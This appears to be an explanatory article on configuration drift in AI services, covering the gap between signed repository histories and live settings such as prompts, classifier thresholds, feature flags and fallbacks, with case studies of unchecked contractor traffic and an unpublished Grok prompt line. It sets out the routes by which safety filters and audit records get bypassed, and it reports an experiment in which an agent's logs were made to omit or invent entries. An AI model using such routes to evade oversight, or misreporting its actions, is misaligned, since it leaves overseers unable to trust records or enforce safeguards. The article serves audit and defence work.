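# Drift between recorded configuration history and what AI services run in production

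## What a configuration record is and what drift means

Configuration drift is a difference between the settings an organisation has on record for a computer system and the settings the system actually runs with. The term is common in cloud computing, where engineers describe the servers and permissions they want in text files and a program builds them. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) identifies causes both during and after set-up. A bug in the program can leave a resource half-configured without an error message. Later, engineers change live machines by hand, often in an emergency, and software updates and automatic scaling also change them.

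An AI service consists of a trained model and the software through which people use it. Its operator can change what the service does by changing its settings, without retraining the model. Many operators keep these settings in a repository, a store of files with a history of every edit, usually managed with the version-control program Git. If they sign each edit, the repository can serve as a record of the service's configuration on any past day. How useful that record is to a customer, a regulator or the operator's own safety staff depends on whether it includes every change anyone made to the live service.

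### Settings outside the weights

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and they stay fixed while the service runs. The service also has settings that the operator can edit at any time.

The most familiar part of a configuration is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's messages. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but results then fell by 3% on one test in a wider set, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces that spring's complaints to this line and two other changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, which governs how long the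 model thinks before it answers, and a faulty rule for clearing old reasoning out of idle sessions. Anthropic released all three changes deliberately, so they are not evidence of drift, but they show how much a service can change while the model's weights stay the same.

The choice of which model weights answer a request is also a setting. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are automated checks for dangerous content, on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can cause the switch to the older model. A configuration record for such a service needs to include both the model versions and the rules for routing requests among them.

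When a classifier gives a score, the safety threshold is the score at or above which the service blocks a request or reply. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the options for customers of the Gemini models: block from a low score upwards, from a medium one, only at a high one, or never. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a developer can set a threshold for each category of harm in each request, and a category without a setting takes a default, which for Gemini 2.5 is Off. So if a configuration file has no line about hate speech, the service still applies a default that the file doesn't record. The classifier matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier of its model Fable 5 after launch so that it would trigger on many fewer harmless requests, and a record of only the threshold could have missed that change.

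For agents (models that act through tools such as e-mail or a command line), AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* lists tool permissions alongside prompts as the things that define behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a teaching example of an agent that is allowed to send e-mail to any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The last group is sampling settings, which control how the service turns a language model's probabilities for the next word or word fragment into text. They include temperature (how readily the service picks less probable candidates) and top-k (how many candidates it can choose from).

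Official templates do not yet cover most of this. The draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards institute, are only for datasets and models and leave whole systems to future work. Zhao points out that controls such as approval gates therefore have no defined field.

### Recorded and effective configuration

The recorded configuration is the set of settings that the signed repository shows as in force at a given time. The effective configuration is the set of settings that govern a given request on a given server at a given time, after all overrides. An override is any rule that replaces a setting's usual value with another. Configuration drift is any difference between the recorded and the effective configuration, whether or not anyone intended it or it has a visible effect. For example, if one server out of a thousand is missing a sentence from its system prompt, that is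 drift even if the answers look the same.

The effective configuration is defined per request because one service can run under many configurations at once. Anthropic's engineers ran into this when they tried to reproduce the reported problems with Claude Code. An internal-only experiment with message queuing made the problems harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the model's reasoning was displayed hid the bug in most command-line sessions. For a while, staff were testing a different configuration from the one the affected customers had.

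"Drift" also refers to two other phenomena. Data drift is a change in inputs, such as when users start to write in another language or ask about an event that postdates the training data. Model drift usually means that a model's results get worse over time, though writers on agents use this and related terms more loosely for shifts in behaviour. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), for instance, cites Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which drift reduced the task success rate by 42% and began after a median of 73 interactions. All of these changes can happen while every setting on every server matches the record, so even a perfect configuration record would not reveal them. Nor does a stable quality score show that the record is correct.

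A borderline case is an agent whose underlying model changes while its deployer keeps the persona, memory and standing rules fixed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), which is about such agents, counts a change in behaviour as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same set-up. None of the deployer's files has changed, but the model version is also a setting, so if the record pins an exact version, an unrecorded replacement is configuration drift. If the record has only an alias such as "latest", the replacement creates no mismatch with the record.

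### What a signed history proves

A commit in Git is a snapshot of the files together with an author, a date, a message and the identifier of the commit before it. Git computes each commit's identifier with a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that changes if any character changes. Because each commit contains the previous one's identifier, the history forms a hash chain, and changing a file in an old commit changes the identifier of that commit and every later one. So, according to Git's *Data Assurance*, anyone who has a commit's identifier can be sure that nothing in the history leading up to it has changed.

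That person must have got the identifier from a safe source, because an operator who controls the repository and the keys could rebuild the whole chain with different contents and sign it again, and the new chain would still verify. Zhao argues that this is true of signed logs in general, since verification cannot rule out a rewritten chain unless another party holds a checkpoint.

A signature ties a commit to a key, and through the key to a person. Git can refuse to merge a branch that contains any commit without a valid signature. How strongly a signature supports a claim of authorship depends on who holds the key. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub makes the commit on that user's behalf, signs it and marks it as verified, according to *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025). In that case, the signature is evidence of which user GitHub recorded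 as logged in.

Commit signatures also do not cover branch and tag references, the pointers Git uses to identify the current commit, and the same survey describes attacks on them. Such attacks could be serious for a configuration record. If "in force" means "at the head of the main branch", someone who moves the pointer back to last month's commit puts last month's thresholds back into force, and every signature is still valid.

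*Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that an attacker without the signing key can take any signed commit and produce a second one with the same files and metadata, a valid signature and a different identifier. The attacker cannot change a threshold this way, since the contents stay identical. But because the same signed content can have more than one identifier, an auditor who blocks or tracks a configuration by its commit identifier alone can miss the second commit. Comparing the contents is more reliable.

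### Integrity and completeness

With those reservations, a signed and hash-chained repository can have integrity, meaning that nothing in it has been altered or removed since it was written. Completeness is a separate property, which a log has if it contains every change that took effect in production. Financial auditors use a related pair of terms, which Zhao borrows from the auditing standard ISA 315: occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that all the events were recorded.

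Integrity checks cannot show that a configuration record is complete. Suppose two operators each change a safety threshold twice and commit both changes, and the second operator then changes it a third time on the live system without a commit. Their repositories are identical, and every signature verifies in both. Any test that reads only the repository must give the same verdict on both operators, even though only the first operator's record is complete, so a test that never errs has to answer "undecidable". Zhao proves this for agents' action logs under an explicit model in which the audited party may leave events out but does not invent any. Zhao also extends the result to hash chains and to checkpoints of whatever entries the party submits, since an omitted event changes neither.

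A single authenticated observation of a live setting that is missing from the repository refutes the claim that the repository is complete, but even ten thousand verified commits do not establish that claim. Supporting it requires evidence that would have revealed an omission if there were one, which in practice means a record that the audited party does not write.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the logs of coding agents. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one agent program, aider, and then made it log falsely. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28. Two language models, asked whether each log was faithful, could not reliably tell the logs with omissions from honest ones. One called 7 of the 14 logs with omissions unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest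 ones. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. These logs recorded an agent's actions rather than an operator's settings, but the same failure applies to configuration records because a hash chain protects only what has already been written down.

Better logging protocols do not close the gap between the record and what runs in production, because their guarantees begin only once an entry exists. A separate rule must specify which events produce an entry. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) discusses several of these protocols. Signed syslog, a standard for protecting system messages, can reveal that a message went missing on its way to the archive. The public logs that browsers use to check website certificates provide proofs that an entry is present and that entries have only been added.

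### The completeness condition

For settings, such a rule can take an exact form. In words: for every server, every time and every kind of request, the fingerprint of the effective configuration is among those that the record allows at that time. A fingerprint is a cryptographic hash of a configuration. Write $E(s,t,k)$ for the effective configuration of server $s$ at time $t$ for requests of kind $k$, $H$ for the hash function, and $A(t,k)$ for the set of fingerprints that the record allows at time $t$ for requests of that kind. The condition is then

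$$\forall s\ \forall t\ \forall k:\quad H\big(E(s,t,k)\big)\in A(t,k).$$

$A$ is a set because operators often introduce a change gradually, and for some hours both the old and the new configuration are legitimate. It depends on $k$ because a configuration that is proper for one kind of traffic can be improper for another. For example, safety testers may need a model without its filters, but the same settings on public traffic should count as a violation. The condition must hold at every moment, so a four-minute deviation between two hourly checks violates it even though neither check detects it.

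The fingerprint covers only the fields that go into it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends keeping a registry of system prompts, comparing the hash of the registered prompt with the hash of the running one at each call, and suspending the agent if they differ. This checks for drift at the right moment, but only in the prompt. In *KYA*, Quadri (2026) defines an agent by its system prompt, model, tools and configuration together, and hashes a fixed list of the fields relevant to policy. This also detects a swapped model or a new tool with write access, but not a change to a field that was left off the list.

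The condition can hold even when the log is missing changes, because it concerns states rather than changes. During a gradual rollout, for example, an engineer could switch a server from the new configuration to the old one and back without logging either change, and the server's fingerprint would be an allowed one throughout. The condition can also fail when the log contains every change that took effect, because one of its entries describes a change that never reached some server. The condition is therefore a better test of a log when the sets $A(t,k)$ are small and the periods with two allowed configurations are short.

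### Four kinds of divergence

Suppose the repository lists a threshold of 0.6, at or above which a service blocks requests about dangerous biology. The live service can differ from this record in four ways, which need different remedies.

An engineer may log in to a server and change a setting from 0.6 to 0.9 without recording the change or telling anyone. The only trace of the change is then on the running server, and a restart may erase it.

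The engineer may instead make the same edit in the web console of the system that distributes settings, which logs who made the change, when, and what the old value was. An investigator who knows about that log can reconstruct what happened, but someone who reads only the repository still can't see the change. AWS lists manual console changes among the common reasons that test and production environments diverge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI said in May 2025 that someone had bypassed its code review for changes to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. That description fits both an edit logged in another system and one logged nowhere.

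In the third kind of drift, some servers have not applied a change that is already in the record. Suppose the operator commits a stricter blocking threshold of 0.5, and 190 of 200 servers apply it. The other ten still block at 0.6, so a request that scores between the two is refused or answered depending on which server handles it. Faults that affect only part of a service are hard to recognise from outside. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on one group of Anthropic's servers corrupted some replies, while a separate routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as saying that the resulting mix of user reports did not point to any single cause.

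Comparing files does not reveal the fourth kind of drift. Every server holds the right file, with the threshold set to 0.6, but a rule elsewhere in the program skips the classifier for traffic with a certain mark. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag for internal use did this to contractors' conversations at Anthropic. A check that hashes the threshold file on each server will pass, even though the threshold has no effect on the marked traffic. To find the difference, someone has to work out which settings apply to a marked request after every override.

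## The paths by which live settings change without a commit

To work out which settings apply to a request, an investigator has to follow the program as it looks up each one. It may read the system prompt from a prompt-management tool, the threshold from a configuration service and the name of a content filter from the request. If two sources give different values, rules in the code determine which one the program uses. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can change how the service behaves. Operators can restrict many of these paths once they know the paths exist.

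### Listing the paths

An engineer can list these paths by working backwards from a single request. For each field that affects the answer (the prompt, model version, threshold, tools and sampling settings), the engineer finds the code that reads it and records every source that code can read from, in order of priority. The next step is to list the people, programs and outside companies that can write to each source. Each branch of the search ends at a source that takes its contents only from the signed repository. The search has to be repeated for each kind of traffic, because a rule may send internal or test requests along a different route.

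Staff can't reliably list everything their service reads. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by an engineer at Meta, describes an attempt to have service owners list the configuration files their services depended on. The lists soon went out of date, and they were hard to get right because a service also depends on whatever its libraries read. Meta now tracks which files its servers read. An operator of AI services could likewise track which settings its services read and treat any read from an unlisted source as a gap in the inventory.

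For a typical AI service the inventory might look like this:

| Path | Who can write to it | Time to take effect | Trace it leaves | Why operators want it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration service | Engineers, automated tools | Seconds | A commit, or the service's own history | Quick changes without a release |
| Feature flag | Engineers, product managers, automatic rollout rules | Seconds | The flag platform's history | Gradual launches, an off switch |
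| Prompt-management tool | Prompt authors, coding agents | The next time the program fetches the prompt | The tool's version history | Rewording without a release |
| Cloud vendor's console | Holders of a role in the cloud account | Often at once | The vendor's account log | Managing filters without writing code |
| Request header | Any caller with permission to use the service | That request only | The request log, if it keeps headers | Testing, settings for one customer |
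| Hotfix build | Engineers on call | One deployment | Build and deployment logs | Repairs during an incident |
| Edit on a server | Anyone with administrator access | At once or after a restart | Often none outside the server | Diagnosing one machine |
| Cached value | Nobody directly | Lasts until the next successful fetch | Usually none | Staying up when the source fails |
| Fallback value | Whoever last edited that line of code | At start-up or after a failure | Usually none when it takes effect | Staying up when no other value is available |

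### Configuration services

A dynamic configuration service, such as Meta's Configerator, sends new settings to running servers without a new software release. @Scale reports that Configerator's updates reach more than a million servers within seconds, and that over 99% of Meta's thousands of services use it for settings they read while running. Thousands of employees, along with automated tools, make changes through it, and at peak several sets of changes land every second. Such fast updates also spread mistakes quickly, as happened in Cloudflare's December 2025 outage.

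A settings change can reach production quickly and still go through the repository. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes an earlier version of Configerator that kept all its settings in Git. Engineers reviewed settings changes the same way they reviewed code changes. After a commit, a program watching the repository picked up the change in about 5 seconds, and the change reached hundreds of thousands of servers 4.5 seconds later. Automated tools also regularly edited settings to move traffic between regions or run load tests. Facebook updated machine-learning models through Configerator as well.

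Even in this design, some settings went live before anyone committed them. Canary testing, which tries a change on part of the live service and compares the results with the rest, ran for about ten minutes before each commit. A test might start on 20 servers and move on to a cluster of thousands. During the test, real users got answers under settings that were not yet in the repository, and if the test failed, the change was never committed. In an AI service with the same arrangement, a blocking threshold could apply to thousands of servers for several minutes and never appear in the Git history.

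Meta's engineers could also start such a test by hand. In @Scale's example, an engineer overrides one value on one of a service's 12 servers and compares that server with the other 11. Its results get worse, and the engineer then has to remove the override. If the results had looked fine and the engineer had forgotten the override, a twelfth of the traffic would have stayed on the overridden value.

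### Feature flags and prompt tools

A feature flag is a rule, evaluated while the service runs, that selects behaviour by user, traffic source or percentage. Flag companies now sell versions for AI products. LaunchDarkly's *AgentControl* describes one that lets an operator keep prompts, model choices and model settings outside the application's code. The application uses a LaunchDarkly library to look up which configuration applies to the current user, then calls the model's provider itself. Edits take effect immediately, without a new deployment. LaunchDarkly suggests, among other uses, applying different safety filters by type of user or geography. The application's repository then contains the call to the library but not the filters.

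SiliconANGLE's *LaunchDarkly launches runtime control layer for the agentic AI era* (2026) reported AgentControl as a new product in May, but LaunchDarkly's *Agent Control* explains that it is the former AI Configs, with an unchanged programming interface. A search of source code or access logs for old edits therefore needs to include the old name too.

According to LaunchDarkly's *Change history*, the company logs edits to resources that include AgentControl configurations. Each entry in the log, formerly called the audit log, shows who made the change, the date, the environment and a comparison of old and new values. How long entries last depends on the customer's plan. Customers on the Developer plan can see only the last 30 days, so an audit at the end of a quarter would find no entries for its first two months.

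Programs can also make these edits. LaunchDarkly's *AgentControl onboarding prompt*, a set of instructions that customers can give to a coding assistant, lists tools for changing a configuration's model, altering its targeting rules or switching it off. It tells the assistant to use these tools where it can instead of sending the user to the website. Langfuse, which makes a prompt-management tool, likewise suggests that users ask an agent to create a prompt version. If the agent works with a person's credentials, the edits it chooses may appear in the log under that person's name.

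GrowthBook, another flag company, uses the missing commit as a selling point. Its *Feature flagging for AI models* points out that swapping a model's identifier in an environment variable or adjusting the temperature through an API often produces no Git commit that a deployment system could track or reverse. GrowthBook puts these settings behind flags, which gives the operator one place to look and a quick way to undo changes, but the changes still aren't in Git. Flags also let more people make changes. At Helix, an image-recognition company that GrowthBook cites as an example, a product manager added candidate models as variations of a flag, with no deployment by engineers. GrowthBook can also reverse a rollout automatically when a chosen measure gets worse, without anyone deciding to do so at the time.

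Prompt-management tools can change more than a prompt's wording. Langfuse's *Prompt Config* describes a block of data attached to each prompt, where an operator can store the model, the temperature and the definitions of an agent's tools. Langfuse versions this block together with the prompt, so a new prompt version may have the same wording as the last one but a different model.

### Cloud consoles

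Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from several developers. An application can fetch its prompt from Bedrock, and an operator can change that prompt's text, model and sampling settings with one API call, documented in AWS's *UpdatePrompt*. The call edits a working draft. To freeze the contents, the operator creates a numbered version, which AWS's *Deploy a prompt to your application using versions in Prompt management* describes as a snapshot. Guardrails, Bedrock's content filters, work the same way, and the edit call documented in AWS's *UpdateGuardrail* always changes the draft.

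If an application points to a fixed version of a guardrail, such as version 7, edits to the draft don't affect it, but if it points to the draft, every saved edit goes live. Agentgateway, a program that routes requests to models, provides a sample configuration file for Bedrock guardrails that points to the draft. If an operator commits a copy of that file, later edits to the draft will change the filter without changing the file. Prompts raise a similar problem, because AWS advises operators to refer to them by identifier and leave the text out of the code. This makes prompts easier to manage, but the commit then contains only a pointer, so a complete record must also include the text it pointed to at each moment.

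AWS's CloudTrail service logs activity in a customer's account. By default, it records who edited a Bedrock resource, when, and from which network address, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. Customers who want more than recent history have to set up a permanent log. CloudTrail records which prompt Bedrock filled in for a call, or which guardrail checked it, only if the customer switches on and pays for "data events". With the default settings, an investigator can find out who edited a guardrail but can't use CloudTrail to show which guardrail checked a particular reply.

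Some settings may also belong to a different account. An organisation can enforce a guardrail across its accounts, and one of AWS's sample log entries shows a request that passed through two guardrails, one owned by the calling account and one by another. The entry includes the findings of both but does not identify which guardrail produced which. A team that lists only the consoles it can log in to will miss the second guardrail.

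In June 2026 AWS added an API that checks content without a guardrail resource (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). The API returns scores but doesn't block anything. The operator sets the threshold and chooses the response in its own application (AWS, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*). Changing the threshold therefore produces no guardrail edit in CloudTrail, and any record of the change has to come from the operator's own systems.

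On Microsoft's cloud, the equivalent filters are in Microsoft Foundry, whose current portal also uses the word "guardrails", while the older portal has "content filters". By default, they block violent, hateful, sexual and self-harm content at medium severity and above, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. Any customer can relax the filters to block only high-severity content, but switching them off requires Microsoft's approval. In the current portal, a guardrail newly assigned to a model or agent takes effect immediately, according to Microsoft's instructions, and the person assigning it needs at least the Foundry Account Owner role. The instructions do not mention a log of such edits, so an operator has to find out separately where Azure keeps one and for how long.

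### Settings that arrive with the request

A request can carry its own configuration. On Foundry, a caller can name a guardrail in the `x-policy-id` header, which Microsoft says overrides the deployment's guardrail for that call. The header does not work for chats that include images, which get the default guardrail. So an operator who uses the header to apply a stricter filter than the default has weaker protection on image requests, even though the calling code is the same. Bedrock has comparable headers for a guardrail's identifier and version, listed in AWS's *Test your guardrail*.

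In AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, a request header can select the system prompt and model by referring to a stored set of settings, which AWS calls a configuration bundle. During an A/B test, which compares two variants on live traffic, a gateway assigns each session to one version of the bundle and puts a reference to that version in the header. The same deployed program can therefore behave differently from one session to the next. Developers can also set the header themselves when they call an agent directly, as AWS's *Use configuration bundles at runtime* shows.

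Bundles have their own version history. Each version points to its parent, much as Git commits do, and AWS's *Configuration bundles* calls the chain a complete history of configuration changes. However, the chain covers only the bundle and is stored outside the signed repository. An automated recommendation feature can add versions to it. The chain also does not show which version a given session used, because that depends on the header.

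A correct header still doesn't guarantee that every setting in the bundle takes effect. For agents built with the Strands framework, AWS recommends a short function that runs before each model call and copies the system prompt from the bundle into the agent. The function in AWS's sample copies nothing else, so if someone creates a bundle version with a new prompt and a new model, the agent gets the new prompt but keeps using the old model. Operators who also want to change the model or tools can use another AWS pattern, in which the program builds a new agent for each request.

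### Hotfixes and edits on a server

A hotfix build is an urgent release outside the usual sequence. If an engineer changes a threshold in a local copy of the code, builds from that copy and never merges the edit, the running program has a value that no commit contains. The build and deployment systems may have logged the release, but not necessarily the line that changed. Engineers with administrator access can also edit a file on one server. According to GrowthBook, the ways for a team without feature flags to reverse a bad change are a hotfix, a hand-edited configuration file and a 3 a.m. call to someone who can log in to a dashboard.

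Engineers can also bypass the release process with environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the machine it runs on. In its advice on surviving outages, LaunchDarkly recommends using them to control how its library connects, so that engineers can change the connection without a full deployment. Its example variable can be set to streaming, polling or offline. The program has to restart to apply the new value, which clears the flag values from its memory. In offline mode, the library returns the fallback values written in the application's code. A variable that seems unrelated to safety can therefore change a threshold that is controlled by a flag.

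### Caches and fallback values

A setting can also differ from the record when nobody has edited anything. Most programs keep a local copy of their settings, which may be out of date. Datadog's flag library checks for a new configuration every 30 seconds by default and keeps the last one it accepted if there is a network error. Tang and colleagues explain that the 2015 version of Configerator stored a copy on each server's disk, so an application could keep running on old settings even if Git and the whole distribution system had failed.

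During an outage, servers already connected to LaunchDarkly keep the last values they received, while newly started ones cannot connect and use the fallback values. A service that automatically adds servers to handle traffic would therefore drift further from its record as traffic grew. The library also returns the fallback when a flag does not exist, so an engineer who deletes old flags may accidentally change a live setting.

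LaunchDarkly's *Fallback Values* warns that fallback values go stale and cause incorrect behaviour during outages. The company advises developers to review the fallback every time they change a flag's rollout, and suggests a fallback stricter than normal for security and compliance settings. GrowthBook describes switching off a flag as an immediate return to the previous known-good configuration, since the program then uses the default in its code, but this is only true if someone has kept that default up to date.

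In AWS's sample code for AgentCore, if the program fails to fetch the configuration bundle, an error handler returns the default system prompt "You are a helpful customer support assistant." and logs nothing. If an operator copied this pattern and kept safety instructions in the bundle, the program would lose all of them after a failed fetch and keep answering.

### Which value takes effect

An inventory also needs the order in which the sources override one another. There is no standard order. In Foundry, a guardrail named in the request overrides the deployment's, and an agent's guardrail overrides its model's. In the AgentCore samples, a value in the bundle overrides the default in the code.

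For a threshold, the usual rule is that the program takes the first value it finds. Number the sources from 1, the highest priority, to $n$, and let $v_i$ be the value that a server currently holds from source $i$, or $\varnothing$ if it holds none. The effective threshold is

$$\theta = v_m,\qquad m=\min\{\,i : v_i\neq\varnothing\,\}.$$

The values are the server's own copies, so two servers with the same rule can have different thresholds. A second rule determines whether the classifier runs at all. Let $c(k)$ be 1 if it runs on traffic of kind $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The service then blocks a reply with score $x$ only if

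$$c(k)=1\quad\text{and}\quad x\geq\theta.$$

Some products apply settings from more than one source at once. When a Bedrock request names a guardrail and the organisation enforces another, both check the content. In that case the inventory has to list every setting that applies, not just the one from the highest-priority source.

### One reply, four outcomes

Suppose an operator's repository sets the safety threshold at 0.80. A configuration service delivers that value to the servers, along with any override entered in its web console, and the override takes priority. The program's fallback value is still 0.90, the official threshold a year ago. A feature flag also skips the classifier for internal traffic. The model writes a reply that the classifier would score at 0.85.

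Under the recorded threshold of 0.80, the service blocks a reply that scores 0.85. The user receives that reply if the server started while the configuration service was down, because the threshold is then 0.90, or if an engineer has set the threshold to 0.95 in the console. The reply also gets through if the request comes from an internal account, because the classifier never runs. None of these three cases requires a change to a file in the repository or on any server.

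These causes can also overlap. The table shows two servers over one morning of ordinary public traffic and omits the few seconds each change takes to arrive.

| Time | Event | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Normal running | 0.80, blocks | 0.80, blocks |
| 10:00 | An engineer enters 0.95 in the console | 0.95, delivers | 0.95, delivers |
| 10:30 | The configuration service fails | 0.95, delivers | 0.95, delivers |
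| 10:40 | Server B restarts | 0.95, delivers | 0.90, delivers |
| 11:00 | The configuration service recovers | 0.95, delivers | 0.95, delivers |
| 11:15 | The engineer removes the override | 0.80, blocks | 0.80, blocks |

The repository shows 0.80 all morning. The console's log has two entries, at 10:00 and 11:15, and an auditor who combined the two records would conclude that both servers used 0.95 in between. But server B used 0.90 for 20 minutes, during which it would have blocked a reply scoring 0.92 that server A delivered. Nobody edited the setting at 10:40, so neither record shows the change. To reconstruct those 20 minutes, the auditor needs the time of the restart, the times of the outage and the fallback value in the build that server B was running.

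## What documented cases of divergence show

For eleven months, a flag at Anthropic exempted one whole category of traffic from the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The traffic came from the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers for use in training. Anthropic disclosed the exemption on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks its models pose.

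### Anthropic's contractor traffic

Anthropic first deployed models with real-time classifiers in May 2025. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic put these classifiers first in its plan, followed by offline monitoring and access controls. But according to The Next Web, the classifiers checked no conversations on the human-feedback platforms from that month until April 2026. Because they had never run there, a monitoring tool that looked only for changes would have found none.

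About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just score a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped the kind of attacker it worries about. Such an attacker could probably have been hired for red-teaming, which means trying to get harmful answers out of a model to find its weaknesses.

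The flag, which Anthropic meant only for internal use, also switched off logging of the classifiers' alerts. An empty alert log normally suggests harmless traffic, but here it meant that nothing had checked the traffic. The missing alerts would have been hard to notice. When Anthropic later searched the old conversations, it flagged 1,197, fewer than four a day against some 400,000 exchanges a day. The live classifiers might have flagged more or fewer, but at a similar rate the missing alerts would barely have changed the company's total. Counting the exchanges the classifiers checked on each platform would have revealed the problem on the first day, because the contractors' platforms would have shown zero.

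With no alerts to go back to, Anthropic had to search the conversations themselves. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the review used transcripts that the company had retained. Anthropic instructed a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every message the contractors had sent. The flagged transcripts fell into three groups:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
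|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

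The evidence for this is good for the 62 transcripts but weaker for the red-teaming ones. If 34 of the 378 had been cases of real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Anthropic also thought red-teaming was the job that would have suited an attacker, because it involves requests for dangerous information. The whole review also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 missed, and The Next Web gives no error rate for it.

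This is the kind of divergence, described earlier, in which a rule elsewhere in the program skips a check whose own settings are correct. The published accounts don't establish whether the repository was also incomplete. If the flag's rule and its use on contractor traffic were both in committed code, the repository was complete, and someone could have worked out from it that the classifiers were off. In that case, the mismatch was with Anthropic's understanding of its safeguards. If someone applied the flag to this traffic in a platform's settings, the repository may not have contained the change. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is explains how Anthropic found the gap.

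The discovery also led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic now acknowledges that its first Risk Report, published that month while the classifiers were still off, did not consider the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. Because the report left out these platforms, where the models were in use, even a careful check of every system it covered would not have corrected the error.

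Anthropic also concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely to exist. This is reasonable, because the error had lasted through eleven months of ordinary operation and one formal risk assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees that this is the right worry. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would now think there was a good chance that they had found a route around them, whereas the usual assumption is a jailbreak, a wording that gets a harmful request past a working filter.

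### A sentence missing from Grok's public prompts

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to repeat antisemitic tropes. xAI published a retrospective that blamed part of the system prompt and quoted from it. The programmer Simon Willison compared the quotation with the prompts that xAI publishes on GitHub, which its staff updated by hand. He points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one quoted sentence, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, appears nowhere in the published history.

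In a post he later deleted, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that the company leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do. He added that an employee had pushed a prompt change without asking anyone at the company to confirm it.

The missing sentence shows that the public history was incomplete, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI's internal records were too. Engineers may have committed the sentence internally without copying it to the public repository, or they may have changed the live prompt by one of the paths that leave no commit. xAI could still quote the sentence afterwards, so at least one copy survived, but that copy could have come from a repository, a tool's log or a running server. Willison's post also doesn't give the times when the sentence was added to the live prompt and removed.

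The gap became known only because xAI quoted the text. Until then, nothing in the public repository's prompt history indicated that a sentence was missing. xAI's next changes did reach the public repository, and Willison (2025) links to two commits the company had shared by 15 July. One added an instruction for Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The other, in a separate file, added an instruction to distrust websites and social-media posts about its own identity, after searches for its surname had turned up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later added three words to the second instruction.

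These commits record small edits in detail, but the history may still be incomplete, because staff who copy prompts by hand choose what to copy and when. With manual copying, a commit's date is the date of publication, which may be later than when Grok started using the text.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic knew about every change that had made its programming tool worse, and it still needed weeks to explain the complaints. Anthropic gives dates for each of the three changes described earlier, which show how they overlapped:

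| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Faulty clearing of reasoning | Limits on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |

The problems also varied between customers on the same day. The lower default did not affect customers who had chosen an effort level, and the faulty clearing affected only sessions resumed after more than an hour. So in the last days of March, a customer could have had both problems, only one or neither. The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the limits on length also affected the new Opus 4.7. Together, these changes looked to Anthropic's staff like a broad and inconsistent decline, which at first they could hardly tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

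The clearing rule shows that a setting can have a very different effect from the one intended. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a customer returned to an idle session, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made the program clear it again on every later turn. The model continued its task without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and customers noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The repeated clearing also stopped the service from reusing stored work from earlier turns, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than they expected.

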